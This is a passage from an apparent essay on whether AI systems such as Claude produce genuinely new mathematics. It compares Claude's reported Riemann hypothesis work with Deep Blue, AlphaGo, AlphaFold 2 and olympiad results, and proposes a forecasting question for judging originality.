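He likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search, but figures from Claude's earlier work on the zeta function suggest that its search was more selective. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude went through 650 unsuccessful ideas before it coordinated about 60 subagents. Few mathematicians would have the patience to try that many, but Deep Blue examined 200 million positions every second. A system that improves a famous result after 650 failures must be fairly good at choosing what to try, so it seems to have at least some of the "nose" that Gowers found missing.

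Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes both old and new ideas. The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses a function that has a multiple zero at every point he wants to count, as $x^3$ has a triple zero at $x = 0$. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counted with their multiplicity, so there can't be many such points.

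Mathematicians detect multiple zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that some simple, new ideas from Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, suggested a substitute, a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which mimics multiplicity. Claude proposed making the chain about $\sqrt{X}$ steps long for a sum over numbers up to $X$. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

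If his account is right, the proof does more than rearrange known results, but it still builds on earlier work, as most proofs do. Even the cap-set solution adapted a method that other mathematicians had published only weeks earlier. The difference between recombining ideas and having new ones is therefore a matter of degree, which makes it a poor basis for a yes-or-no milestone.

Gowers's cap-set test has a similar weakness. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that the test has no deadline, and predicts that people will argue about whether the method was already in the training data. It would be easier to judge how mathematicians use a proof afterwards. A forecasting question could be whether, within two years of an AI-written proof, mathematicians will have solved at least five other open problems using a method they credit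 to the proof. That would measure whether the idea was useful and new to the experts, without anyone searching the training data.

### Four results compared

AlphaGo combined familiar techniques into a program far stronger than any before it, which was good evidence that those techniques could still produce large improvements. It was also a specialised system with much more engineering behind it than earlier Go programs. It was six to ten years ahead of the trend, which is a large lead, but so few people had worked on Go that it was only modest evidence about what would happen in busier fields.

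AlphaFold 2 deserves more weight under Christiano's rule because it came about seven to nine years early in a field with over a hundred competing groups. Yudkowsky thought that many of the pieces had precedents, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. The new design is evidence that developers were still finding ideas. AlphaFold 2 could only predict protein structures, so it was little evidence of broader ability.

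Olympiad organizers choose problems that talented school students can solve in a few hours, so winning a gold medal doesn't require new mathematics. An AI winning gold is still evidence against the view that existing ways of building AI are exhausted. It is also some evidence of broad ability, because the winning systems were general-purpose language models. Scores rose steadily from 2024 to 2026, which gives little reason to think there was a sudden leap in capability.

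In August, the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from Claude's approaches to the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Anthropic didn't expect one either. They may have been right about those approaches, but three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof by another route. Progress this fast is very hard to explain if existing methods are exhausted, even allowing for the months Alpöge spent guiding the work. It is still unclear how far the proof counts against the claim that "no new ideas are being found." "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will probably need years to extract the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.
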